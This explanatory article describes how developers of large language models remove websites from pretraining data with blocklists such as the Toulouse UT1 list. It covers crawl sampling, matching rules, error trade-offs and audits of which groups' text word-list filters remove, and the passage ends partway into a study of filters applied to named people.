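# Website blocklists in AI training data and the value judgments they contain

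## How websites are selected for AI training data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of that learning, the examples are mostly web pages and total trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Developers exclude some pages because of their text and others because of the site they come from. To exclude pages by site, they usually use a source blocklist, a list of websites or addresses whose pages they remove regardless of content. An allowlist names either the only sources developers may use or the exceptions to a blocklist.

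A few large companies crawl the web themselves. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), almost everyone else who publishes anything about their data starts from Common Crawl, an archive that a small California nonprofit has been building since 2008. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. Most of what outsiders know about site selection is therefore about how people filter this archive. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that many developers treat their own methods as trade secrets.

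### What the crawler collects before any list applies

Common Crawl is a sample of the web. Each month its crawler fetches about 3 billion pages from a database that held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and the number of pages it takes from a site depends on the site's rank. The staff rank sites by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others:

$$H(x)=\sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

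Here *d(y,x)* is the smallest number of links needed to get from site *y* to site *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to *x* adds nothing. Unlike Google's PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important sites, harmonic centrality counts all sites at the same distance equally. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a slide deck by the archive's crawl engineer, describes harmonic centrality as more robust against link spam than PageRank.

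This ranking is by registrable domain, which is the part of an address that someone registers, such as example.com, together with everything under it. One registrable domain can have many hosts, which are full site names such as blog.example.com. In a reply to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on the archive's mailing list, Nagel described the crawl as a stratified sample in which each registrable domain is a stratum and its centrality rank determines the sample size. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for the top domains and 1,000 for domains that ranked below 64 million or were new to the crawler. The crawler often stays far below these limits on big sites because it obeys site owners' restrictions and limits the load on their servers. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented.

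English made up 46.6% of the pages in 2022, and Russian, the next language in Nagel's table, made up 5.9%. Part of the gap arises because multilingual sites tend to serve the crawler English pages, since it requests English versions and runs from a data centre in Virginia.

Nobody can say exactly how large this distortion is. In an audit of a filter, skew is the difference between a group's share of the data before filtering and its share after. For the crawl, the starting point is the whole web, and Common Crawl's staff told Baack that they do not know how big that is. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, avoided this problem by simulating a smaller crawl within pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. Limited to 10% of those pages, the simulated crawl reached 223 top-level domains (.com, .de, .uk and so on) when it took hosts in order of centrality,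 and 422 when it took them in random order. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, used centrality to choose training documents. They call it a new axis of bias but did not measure its effect on languages and regions.

High-ranked hosts do not tend to have better text. Across 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff found a correlation of −0.08 between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and the share of its pages that passed a quality filter. He estimates that one crawl from early 2024 missed 58 million pages that a classifier would have kept, all at addresses the crawler already knew. The .uk domain has 6.1% of the hosts but 23% of these missed pages. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages resemble the fetched ones.

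The archive has its own blocklist for spam. In October 2017, the crawler collected 56 million pages from a cluster of 70,000 linked junk domains before anyone stopped it. Staff now look for low-ranking domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. Nagel wrote in a reply to *New to Common Crawl* (Player One, 2018) that about 350,000 domains were excluded as spam. The staff don't filter other content, on principle. The director told Baack that a researcher may want to count hate speech, so filtering it out is "up to the downstream user".

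### From the archive to a training token

The downstream user of a crawl first extracts the prose from raw web pages, leaving out menus, advertisements and footers. The user then filters the pages by address, language and text, removes duplicates, scores the remaining pages for quality, and decides how much of each kind of text to include in the training mix. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how much text each filter kept and removed. The model's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls.

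| Step | Share of documents removed | Share of processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Length | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Too few letters and digits | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within a page | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Clean-up of single lines | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| English only | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Questionable sentences | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Quality classifiers | 0% | 24.6% |

About 15% of the documents, or 38.7 billion, remained. The developers then removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate, which left 9.7 billion. The quality classifiers, small models that score a page by how closely it resembles examples someone chose as good, removed nothing at this stage. The developers used the classifiers' scores at the end, when they sorted the pages into 24 topics, set a share for each topic, and within each topic repeated the high-scoring pages and kept fewer of the low-scoring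 ones. The final pretraining mix, which also included scientific papers and program code, came to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Developers like address filters because they are cheap, as the first line of the table shows. Filtering a quarter of a trillion documents by address cost roughly $190 of the run's total of about $11,300, since it doesn't require processing the pages' text. To build the RefinedWeb corpus, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues checked every address against a list of 4.6 million domains before extracting the text, and also scored addresses for suspicious words (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023). A list can also catch problems that a page's text doesn't reveal, such as malware on a site with ordinary prose.

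The order of the filters varies. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe a German model they built at the Fraunhofer institute IIS, for which they applied the address filter after text extraction and after the language, line and document filters. *Olmo 3* notes that its filters keep the same documents in any order and that only the amount of computation changes. However, the order also affects how many pages each filter removes, because a page that several filters would reject is counted only under the first of them to run. The count for a list that runs first includes pages that a length rule would have removed anyway, so its 0.9% is not comparable with the figure for a list that runs fourth.

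An address filter that blocks a registrable domain excludes every page under it, while a text filter can exclude one page of a site and keep another. Text filters include word lists, quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers, which score text for insults, hate or sexual content. Most published audits examine text filters, and their findings cannot be applied to website lists without separate evidence.

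### Reasons for removing a site

Developers use blocklists to exclude different kinds of websites. FineWeb's blocklist covers adult content. RefinedWeb's covers fraudulent and adult sites, with violence and gambling classed as "adult". *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on English and Chinese text, mentions only known malicious domains. Gold and colleagues used a public list from a university in Toulouse to filter out pornography, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news.

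These reasons for listing a site require different knowledge. Listing a site for adult content requires someone to look at what it shows, while listing it for malware requires knowing what it does to a visitor's computer. Poor text, meaning keyword spam or machine-made filler, is less useful for training, and a text filter can often find it without a list. Unreliability depends on a news site's conduct over time, which some organisations express as a reliability rating, a score for the journalistic practice of the whole site. State control depends on who owns or directs an outlet, even if its reports are accurate. Piracy depends on whether a site has the right to distribute its text, so a site can be listed for piracy even if it hosts good textbooks.

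Website owners can refuse crawlers, usually in a file called robots.txt, and their refusal is not a judgment of the site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that such refusals kept Common Crawl's crawler off 9.5% of the million most visited sites in 2025.

Some sites are left out for practical reasons. RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia and arXiv, the archive of scientific papers, because its developers expected users to add clean copies of both from elsewhere. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) makes it easy to compare filtered corpora with the raw crawls, as it provides site-level counts for 96 crawls and the addresses in three filtered corpora. Such comparisons show which sites are missing, but the reasons have to come from the developers' documentation.

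### Value judgments and the two kinds of error

A choice about removing a website is a value judgment if two people who agree on every fact about the site could still disagree about removing it. This test is more useful than two broader positions on neutrality, which don't help with a particular list. Penedo and colleagues list "neutral filtering" among RefinedWeb's design principles, meaning simple rules, no machine-learned filters apart from language detection, and an address filter only for adult content. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that data is never neutral because it encodes the values of the people who produce and select it.

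Whether a site served malware last week is a factual question, but whether a model should learn from gambling sites is a value judgment that more evidence about the sites will not settle. Calling a site unreliable involves both, since the number of false stories it has published is a fact and how many are too many is a judgment. Even calling text poor involves some of each. Penedo and colleagues tested FineWeb's filters by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks. The scores are facts, but using those eight tests, all in English, to measure what a corpus is good for is a value judgment.

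Every filter makes two kinds of error. It keeps pages that should go, and it removes pages that should stay; the second kind is a false positive. Reducing one usually increases the other, and the threshold expresses which is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a page fits the reason for removal, *K* the cost of keeping a page that fits, and *R* the cost of removing a page that does not. Removal is the better bet when *pK* > (1 − *p*)*R*, that is, when

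$$p > \frac{R}{R+K}$$

A filter that removes a page when its probability of being unwanted reaches 0.5 treats wrongful removals and wrongful inclusions as equally bad. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes a wrongful removal count nine times as much as a wrongful inclusion. Thresholds in real pipelines imply similar weightings, though developers seldom describe them that way. FineWeb and Olmo 3 keep a page only if a classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for being English. If that score is treated as a probability, which is only roughly correct, the threshold implies that including a non-English page is almost twice as bad as losing an English one (0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.9).

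The threshold for listing a website on a downloaded blocklist depends on how much evidence the compilers wanted before adding a site and how readily they remove one, and it isn't stated as a number.

A blocklist's error rate can be domain-weighted, which counts sites, or page-weighted, which counts pages. Suppose a list of 1,000 domains is right about 999 small sites with 1,000 pages each and wrong about one blogging platform with a million pages. Its error rate is 0.1% when domain-weighted and 50% when page-weighted. Penedo and colleagues found popular blogging platforms on commonly used blocklists, so this kind of error does occur.

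### Five choices behind every list

Anyone who removes websites from training data settles five questions, sometimes without noticing.

1. Which categories count? Fraunhofer's researchers removed advertising and fake news. FineWeb's address filter was for neither.
2. Which error weighs more? Too little filtering leaves gibberish in the data, and too much leaves a corpus too small to train on. RefinedWeb's makers spent effort on reducing false positives; a team that takes a public list as it comes accepts whatever balance its compilers struck.
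3. Who keeps the list? Olmo 3's developers reused the banned words from the address filters of FineWeb and RefinedWeb, so a decision made for one corpus now shapes a model from another organisation.
4. How large a unit goes? It can be a single address, a host or a registrable domain. Ostendorff found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in pages' quality scores, depending on the classifier, lies between hosts. The rest lies between pages of the same host, where no site-level verdict can reach it.
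5. What happens to sites that nobody has listed? RefinedWeb's 4.6 million domains would cover at most 13% of the 35 million from which Common Crawl fetched pages in a typical month around 2022. With a blocklist the remainder stays in, subject to the later text filters. With an allowlist it goes. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data in the second way, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, and a site that no Reddit user had shared had no way in.

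## Choosing a website blocklist and matching pages against it

Few developers compile their own blocklist. The makers of RefinedWeb, FineWeb, the multilingual corpus OSCAR and the French language model Lucie all used UT1, a list from the Université Toulouse Capitole that is named after an old abbreviation for the university. The university was already publishing it in 2004 for use on proxies, which relay web requests from an institution's users and can block some of them. A copy on GitHub, cbuijs (2018), was still receiving changes in January 2026.

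### A filter for a campus network

Fabrice Prigent keeps the list. *RPZ* (Prigent, 2014), a set of slides on students' own phones and laptops, describes the setting, a centralised university of law, management and economics with 20,000 students and a filtering proxy. *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet* (2005), an older set of slides from OSSIR, a French association for computer security, gives the reasons for filtering. Undesirable sites took up 30% of the bandwidth, minors used the network, some content was illegal, and staff wanted to catch infected computers. The slides also give productivity as a reason, and list games, casinos and the press under that heading.

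So a site's presence on UT1 often isn't an accusation. Newspapers have their own category, probably because they distract people from work. UT1 also has a radio list "to prevent radio listening", according to the README file for the lists (Prigent, 2020).

In 2005 the collection had 604,000 entries in 12 blacklists, and staff added 50 to 200 a day. In one week the proxy refused 8,876 requests for adult pages, and users asked for ten sites to be whitelisted. There was about one complaint a week. A student could see a wrong block and object to it, but no one sees a block when a training pipeline drops a website. The OSSIR slides also warn against copying the set-up elsewhere, because a university should filter little, a company more, and a school or a home most, so results will differ.

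Schools took up the list early. *squid-skolelinux* (Hilaire, 2004) describes a plan to feed it automatically into a version of Linux for schools. In *Question écrite n° 96992*, Glavany, a member of the French parliament, asked whether a different, commercial product with a secret list kept teenagers from the sites of a family-planning service, gay associations and a condom maker. In its 2011 reply, the education ministry called the Toulouse list a national reference and pointed to an online form for requesting additions and removals. It also said that each head of school sets the filtering policy according to the pupils' ages and the school's aims, which means someone at the school can switch a category off.

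According to Prigent, the adult list combines outside databases, sites found by a robot, Prigent's own additions and contributions from 16 named people, including one with a Belgian military address and one at an Australian university. Scripts also search the proxy's logs for addresses that look inappropriate. The README includes the note "OF COURSE, mistakes may exist" and an address for corrections.

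In January 2020 the adult list had 1,996,149 domains and 68,212 single addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly 3.7 million records about two years later, with two or three updates a week. The list therefore grew by more than 2,000 entries a day, which is more than a person can look at. Most of them must have come from the robot and the outside databases, whose makers had their own ideas of what counts as adult. UT1 itself defines the category in one line, as sites "from erotic to hard pornography".

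That line appears in *UT1 Blacklists* (olbat, 2017), another GitHub copy, which showed 65 lists in October 2024. Some contain sites that almost nobody would miss, such as 135,544 that deliver malware. Others cover banks (1,896 sites), the press (4,574) and cookery (28). A few are allowlists, which cover sites suitable for children under ten, educational sites for French libraries, and 20 sex-education sites that "can be misdetected as porn". A developer who blocked everything in the collection would lose all of these. Other lists cover fake news (1,085 sites) and sects (145), the latter described only as "Sect". OpenWrt, free software for home routers, offers what appear to be the same categories, and by April 2026 one of them was called "ai".

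### What RefinedWeb's makers took and what they checked

Penedo and colleagues selected ten of the categories for RefinedWeb. The table compares the size of their copy, from around 2023, with the size in October 2024.

| Category | Contents | RefinedWeb's copy | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | erotic and pornographic sites | 4,516,478 | 4,642,992 |
| phishing | phishing, malware | 42,445 | 135,598 |
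| dating | dating sites | 3,829 | 4,262 |
| gambling | online casinos | 1,365 | 5,661 |
| filehosting | hosts of files, videos, music | 909 | 939 |
| ddos | sites related to attacks that overload servers | 421 | 421 |
| agressif | hate, racism | 390 | 394 |
| chat | online chat | 244 | 264 |
| mixed adult | sites with some adult content | 153 | 157 |
| arjel | gambling sites regulated in France | 69 | 69 |

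The adult list supplies 98.9% of the 4.57 million entries. Most of the judgments people might dispute are in the remainder. The 69 sites in the last row are legal businesses overseen by a French regulator. The chat and file-hosting sites were excluded for a technical reason, since their pages tend to hold little connected prose. The ten lists do not include UT1's lists for drugs, pirated software and fake news, or its list of sites that explain how to make bombs and other dangerous material, which had 50 entries in 2024.

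Two developers who both "filter gambling with UT1" may remove quite different sites if they copied the list at different times. UT1's gambling list quadrupled in size between RefinedWeb's copy and October 2024. Copies also become outdated, and users of one software library for querying UT1 have to download updates by hand, according to Docs.rs' *ut1_blocklist*.

Penedo and colleagues tested the list on 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%, with between 1 and 79,000 matches per entry. They then inspected by hand every entry with more than 4,000 matches and removed those they considered benign, such as pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. These numbered fewer than 100 but accounted for a significant part of the matched pages. The appendix gives no figure for that part, so the corrected list's removal rate is known only to be below 0.73%.

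Inspecting only the entries with the most matches is an efficient way to save text, since an afternoon or two on the biggest sites recovers more pages than weeks on small ones. But it leaves most of the list unexamined. If every inspected entry had more than 4,000 matches, there were at most 6,040,000 / 4,000 = 1,510 of them, or 0.03% of the list. Many of the other entries may have matched nothing in the test, but a thousand wrongly listed sites with 3,000 matches each would have accounted for about half of all removals without being inspected.

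Small sites had almost no chance of being inspected. In 2022, Common Crawl took at most 1,000 addresses per crawl from the lowest-ranked domains, so such a site could not reach 4,000 matches in a single crawl, whatever it contained. A local clinic or small publisher put on the adult list by mistake therefore stayed there. The inspection reduced the list's page-weighted error but barely reduced its domain-weighted error, as the previous section defines them.

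The threshold also corresponds to far more pages at full scale. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) puts Common Crawl's archive for 2013 to 2023 at 251 billion pages, about 300 times the size of the test. If the test pages were a fair sample of the archive, a site just under the threshold would have around 1.2 million page copies there, counting repeat visits to the same page.

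Inspecting matches can reveal sites that were wrongly flagged, but an adult site missing from UT1 produces no match, so the test could not have shown how many such sites remained.

### Three levels of matching

Each entry on a blocklist is a string of characters, and the filtering program needs a rule for which pages the entry covers. Suppose a blogging platform owns example.com and gives each author a host. Anna, who writes about soup, has anna.example.com, and Ben, who writes erotic fiction, has ben.example.com. To check Ben's page at https://ben.example.com/stories/3, the program follows these steps.

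1. It strips the "https://" and separates the host, ben.example.com, from the path, /stories/3.
2. It finds the registrable domain. For this it needs a table of the endings under which people can register names, because the last two parts of an address are not always enough: in shop.example.co.uk the registrable domain is example.co.uk.
3. It looks up the full address, the host and the registrable domain in the blocklist, or only some of these, depending on how someone wrote the program.

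Programs differ in the third step. In a crawler filter from the open-source foundation Apache, a host rule applies only to that exact host name, while a domain rule applies to every host name that ends in the domain. In Google's Chrome browser, according to Chromium's *URL Blocklist filter format*, an entry for a host also covers its subdomains unless the administrator puts a dot in front of it. The same entry can therefore block a single host in one program and all of its subdomains as well in another.

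| Entry and rule | Ben's story 3 | Ben's other pages | Anna's soup | The platform's own pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| example.com, as a domain | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| example.com, as an exact host | kept | kept | kept | removed |
| ben.example.com, as a host | removed | removed | kept | kept |
| the full address of story 3 | removed | kept | kept | kept |

Now suppose the platform has 20,000 authors with 50 pages each, a million pages in all, and 40 of the authors write erotica. Forty host entries would remove only those authors' 2,000 pages. One domain entry would remove all million pages, including 998,000 by the other 19,960 authors. By the inequality in the previous section, with *p* = 0.002, the domain entry is the better choice only if keeping an adult page is at least 499 times as bad as losing an ordinary one.

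These numbers are small for a real platform. A collection hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has about 75 billion web addresses, and 383 million of them, or roughly one in 200, are on wordpress.com.

The same loss can happen even if nobody lists the whole platform. If a developer shortens every entry to its registrable domain to save memory or simplify the lookup, an accurate entry for ben.example.com becomes example.com, which also blocks Anna's soup pages. On platforms that put authors in the path, as in example.com/anna, host matching can't tell authors apart, so the filter has to match full addresses or the beginnings of addresses.

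UT1 has a file of domains and a file of single addresses for each category. Abadji and colleagues note that the file of single addresses makes it possible to catch adult pages on social networks and other sites where users upload the content. Single addresses made up 3.3% of the entries in the adult list of January 2020.

The RefinedWeb paper is less clear about how its filter matched entries. Penedo and colleagues call the 4.6 million entries "domains" in the body of the paper, "URLs" in the appendix and "links" in the table of categories. Their second blocklist, which covers good sources that they expected users to add separately, mixes registrable domains such as wikipedia.org, reddit.com and github.com with a host, ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, which belongs to the US National Institutes of Health and carries many biomedical papers. Blocking only that host leaves the institutes' other pages in the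 corpus, whereas shortening the entry to nih.gov would also remove their health advice for patients.

### Scoring the words in an address

No list keeps up with new sites, so Penedo and colleagues also removed pages whose addresses contained suspicious words. They sorted the words into three levels of severity:

- A strict word leads to removal wherever its letters occur, even inside another word or broken up by dots and hyphens. "Groupsex" is one. The level exists because some sites split such words to get past filters.
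- A hard word, such as "porn" or "orgy", leads to removal if it occurs as a whole word.
- A soft word, such as "sex", "webcam" or "escort", leads to removal only if the address contains at least two of them.

The soft level removes a page only if its address has at least two soft words, which protects medical and legal pages because their addresses often have just one. The strict level leaves out short, ambiguous strings such as "ass", which would match every address containing "massachusetts". The rules still make predictable mistakes. They keep an address ending in /sex-education, which has one soft word, but remove one ending in /sex-education-webcam-lesson, which has two. They would also remove a page about fitting a webcam in a Ford Escort if its address contained both "webcam" and "escort".

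Penedo and colleagues decided to filter adult content by web address alone because studies had found that classifiers remove too much text from minorities and that word lists applied to page text remove legal and medical pages. Their filter still used both methods indirectly. It looked for certain words in addresses, and the team chose those words by looking through the data, guided by pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, scored as extreme. A wrong score could not remove a page directly, but it could lead the team to choose a word that then removed pages across the web.

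Matching words in web addresses works best for sites that use the Latin alphabet. Only 0.06% of the addresses in the Hugging Face collection contain characters outside the basic Latin set. A Japanese or Arabic word in a path usually appears as percent signs and codes, which an English word list will not match.

### What other developers did with the same list

Abadji and colleagues used UT1 to label pages and did not remove any because of it. Their corpus, OSCAR 22.01, comes from a single crawl at the end of 2021, and each page has notes on its length, its noise and whether its address is on the adult list. They call these notes non-destructive filters. Someone building a chatbot for children can drop the labelled pages, and someone studying pornography, or the list itself, can keep them. Keeping every page takes more storage, and users may never look at the labels, but anyone who suspects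 a mistake can still check the page.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed the pages. They describe the step in one sentence and cite UT1 as the source. In their tests on small models, the first round of filtering raised the scores. But that round combined the blocklist with a language threshold and rules on quality and repetition, so the blocklist's effect can't be separated from the rest. If it matched about as few pages as it did for RefinedWeb, it probably contributed little to the gain. According to FineWeb's documentation, a significant number of documents in the finished corpus could still count as toxic or harmful.

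This choice also affects datasets built from FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus that starts from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so that corpus lacks any pages the address filter had already removed.

Lucie's web data was filtered with UT1 in two ways. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, took their English web pages from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb, which had already been filtered with the list. They took their French, German, Spanish and Italian pages from RedPajama v2, whose makers had tagged addresses from UT1 much as OSCAR's had, and removed the tagged ones. They describe the tags as indicating "toxicity". That description is far from the list's original purpose, since a campus network may block a casino or dating site that contains no toxic sentences.

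The Lucie team also checked each site's robots.txt. They dropped sites that had refused Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024 and sites that had no such file. A missing file usually means that the owner never thought about the matter, and whether to treat it as permission or refusal is a value judgment. Many crawlers treat it as permission, but Gouvert and colleagues treated it as a refusal because they wanted data without any sign of an opt-out under the EU's copyright directive.

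The strictest of these projects is the Japanese one. Okazaki and colleagues judged that UT1's coverage of Japanese pages might be insufficient, and they made a list of harmful Japanese expressions. They first used it on single pages, removing a page if such expressions made up more than 5% of its characters. After removing duplicates they turned to whole hosts. A host went if it met any one of these criteria:

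- It is on UT1.
- More than 0.1% of its pages contain the name of a dating site.
- More than 0.5% of its pages contain a harmful expression.
- It belongs to Wikipedia, which they planned to add from a clean copy.
- It belongs to 5ch.net, a large anonymous message board.

The percentages are so low that 11 pages mentioning a dating site are enough to remove a host with 10,000 pages. If a host has fewer than 1,000 pages in the corpus, a single mention of a dating site exceeds the limit, and if it has fewer than 200, so does a single harmful expression. A local newspaper that once reported on a dating app could lose its whole archive this way.

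Okazaki and colleagues explain in a footnote that they put recall ahead of precision, preferring to block harmless sites rather than miss harmful ones, in order to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. As a result, they write, the list includes "a lot of non-harmful websites". Developers rarely state so openly which error they consider worse. RefinedWeb's developers started from the same French list but put precision ahead of recall.

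The host filter reduced the Japanese corpus from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million, a loss of 6.7%. The corpus lost 11.5% of its characters, because the removed pages averaged about 3,300 characters and the rest about 1,800. Some of the removed text came from Wikipedia and some from the message board, but the published totals don't separate the criteria, so the share of harmless hosts in the loss is unknown. The loss is still well above the 0.73% that UT1 matched in RefinedWeb's test or the 0.9% that Olmo 3's address filter removed, even though page-level filters had already removed most of the bad text from the Japanese corpus.

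Large companies disclose less about their training data. Google's sister company DeepMind removed explicit pages from the data for its Gopher model with SafeSearch, the filter that Google applies to its own search results, as Penedo and colleagues note. A site owner can look up a domain on the UT1 blocklist and write to the university in Toulouse that maintains it, but outsiders can't download SafeSearch's classifications as a list, so they can't repeat the filtering or count its mistakes. Meta hasn't published the training data for Llama 3.

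### Lists of piracy sites

UT1's warez category, which covers pirated software and media, had 1,507 sites in 2024. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, refers to more formal piracy lists. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 1.2 of its copyright chapter commits signatories to keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the EU and the European Economic Area recognise as infringing copyright persistently, repeatedly and on a commercial scale. The measure also provides for a public EU web page linking to the lists those bodies issue.

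This measure moves the decision to people with legal authority and leaves a record. A site owner can contest a court's ruling, and a developer can cite it. The measure is narrow, since it doesn't cover a site that only an American or Indian court has condemned. It also applies at the time of crawling, so someone who trains on ten-year-old pages from an archive has to decide whether to apply today's lists to them, including pages from domains that have since changed hands.

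You can't tell from a text whether a site has the right to distribute it, so neither a text filter nor a list of adult sites can replace a list of piracy sites.

### A French-kept list and the world's languages

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus of text in languages other than English, built from the 60% of Common Crawl's extracted documents that FineWeb's English filter had left over. Its pipeline applied the Toulouse blocklist before sorting pages by language, so the list affected the training text of every language in the corpus.

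It is hard to establish how well UT1 covers different languages. Its sites come from the browsing of people at a French university, from volunteers who are mostly European, judging by their addresses, and from outside databases and search engines. It therefore probably covers French sites and large international sites well, and sites in languages such as Thai or Amharic less well. A count of entries by language would largely answer the question, but neither the Prigent README nor the category table in the olbat copy includes one. The best direct evidence comes from Okazaki and colleagues, who found some Japanese sites on the list, but too few to rely on.

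When a blocklist covers few sites in a language, more pornography and spam remain in that language's share of the corpus, and more of the list's errors may go uncorrected. Most of the people who reported wrong blocks to Toulouse had their own browsing filtered with the list, and few of them read Thai. RefinedWeb's inspection does not help much with these errors, because a site in a smaller language is less likely to have 4,000 pages in a test.

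Staff at Common Crawl used a different method to choose Arabic websites as starting points for the crawler. Human annotators rated the quality of pages from the candidate domains, and a language model sorted the domains by theme and could also reject them. The staff discarded every domain that either the annotators or the model rejected, and wrote that they preferred to be cautious and risk a false positive. Combining rejections this way increases that risk. If the annotators and the model each wrongly reject 5% of the good sites, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). A rejected site may never enter the archive unless the crawler finds it through a link from another site.

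## Whose text word lists and toxicity filters remove

Researchers have studied the mistakes of text filters much more closely than those of website lists. The best-known audit concerns C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and used to train the T5 model. One of their filters dropped every page containing any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Like the Toulouse blocklist, this list was first used for something else, in this case to keep rude words out of the suggestions a search engine offers as someone types. A wrong entry does almost no harm there, since the user can still type the word, but in a training pipeline it removes every page on which the word occurs.

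### A single word removes the page

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published copies of C4 with and without the word filter. The filter removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, cutting the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens and the pages that were kept about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

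Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the filter had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, which held 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, the word list's main subject. Others dealt with science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, which Google also wanted to remove.

Some groups of people appear in the lost pages more than others. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbians", "muslims" and "caucasians", and measured how strongly each went together with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

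$$\text{PMI}(t,r)=\log\frac{P(t,r)}{P(t)\,P(r)}$$

Here *t* means that a page mentions the term and *r* that the filter removes it. The value is zero if the filter removes pages with the term as often as pages in general, and higher if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. The paper gives no removal rates for the terms, so the share of pages mentioning "gay" that C4 lost is unknown. In a hand check of 50 removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the checked pages did fit the reason for removal, though people who cite this audit tend to leave that out.

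Dodge and colleagues measured removal rates by dialect. They assigned each page its most likely dialect using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to learn which words are typical of which American neighbourhoods.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Removed by the word list | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
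| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Based on these figures, African American English made up about 0.11% of the pages before the word list ran. The list removed two fifths of that text, but the dialect was already very scarce for reasons earlier in the pipeline. One possible reason is the language filter, which kept a page only if its probability of being English was at least 0.99. By the inequality in the first section, that threshold treats keeping a non-English page as 99 times as bad as losing an English one.

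The dialect model classifies text by vocabulary, and the filter's word list includes a reclaimed form of a racial slur that Black speakers use among themselves, so the same words may trigger both. This overlap partly explains the harm, but it also weakens the dialect figures, because some informal, explicit spam may have been classified as African American English.

The audit also covers geography, but only for the pages that remained after filtering. Of 175,000 addresses sampled from the finished corpus, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, or about 27 pages. All four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many of their websites run on servers abroad, so the true gap is probably smaller. The gap also can't be attributed to the word list, because the crawl itself is already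 skewed.

The list also affected T5's vocabulary of word pieces, which came from the filtered text. The vocabulary has no piece for "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists at all.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can compare C4's data before and after filtering, which is unusual. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, which they found mainly through public leaderboards. They sorted the developers' methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight strategies, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, website blocklists and human review.

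Stranisci and Hardmeier found no filtering strategy mentioned for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova. Other developers mention filtering without describing it. Google's report on Gemini, for example, refers to safety filtering "based on our policies", and its report on the smaller Gemma models mentions heuristics and classifiers without naming them. Most developers release neither the filtering scripts nor the filtered-out text. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, disclosure improved for a while after researchers began criticising web-scale training data around 2021, then declined as developers focused on making models safer after pretraining.

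Falcon, the model trained on RefinedWeb, is the only entry in the survey's classification that uses a website blocklist. Several developers outside the survey also use one, as the previous section showed, but the rarity of blocklists in the survey helps explain why there are so few audits of them. Without the developers' own data, auditors can only run public filters on public web pages.

### Seven filters on named people

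Stranisci and Hardmeier used five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. A program found the names of people in the text and matched them to Wikipedia and to Wikidata, its companion database, which records gender and place of birth. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The researchers grouped these people by gender and as either "Western" or "post-colonial", a term that covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

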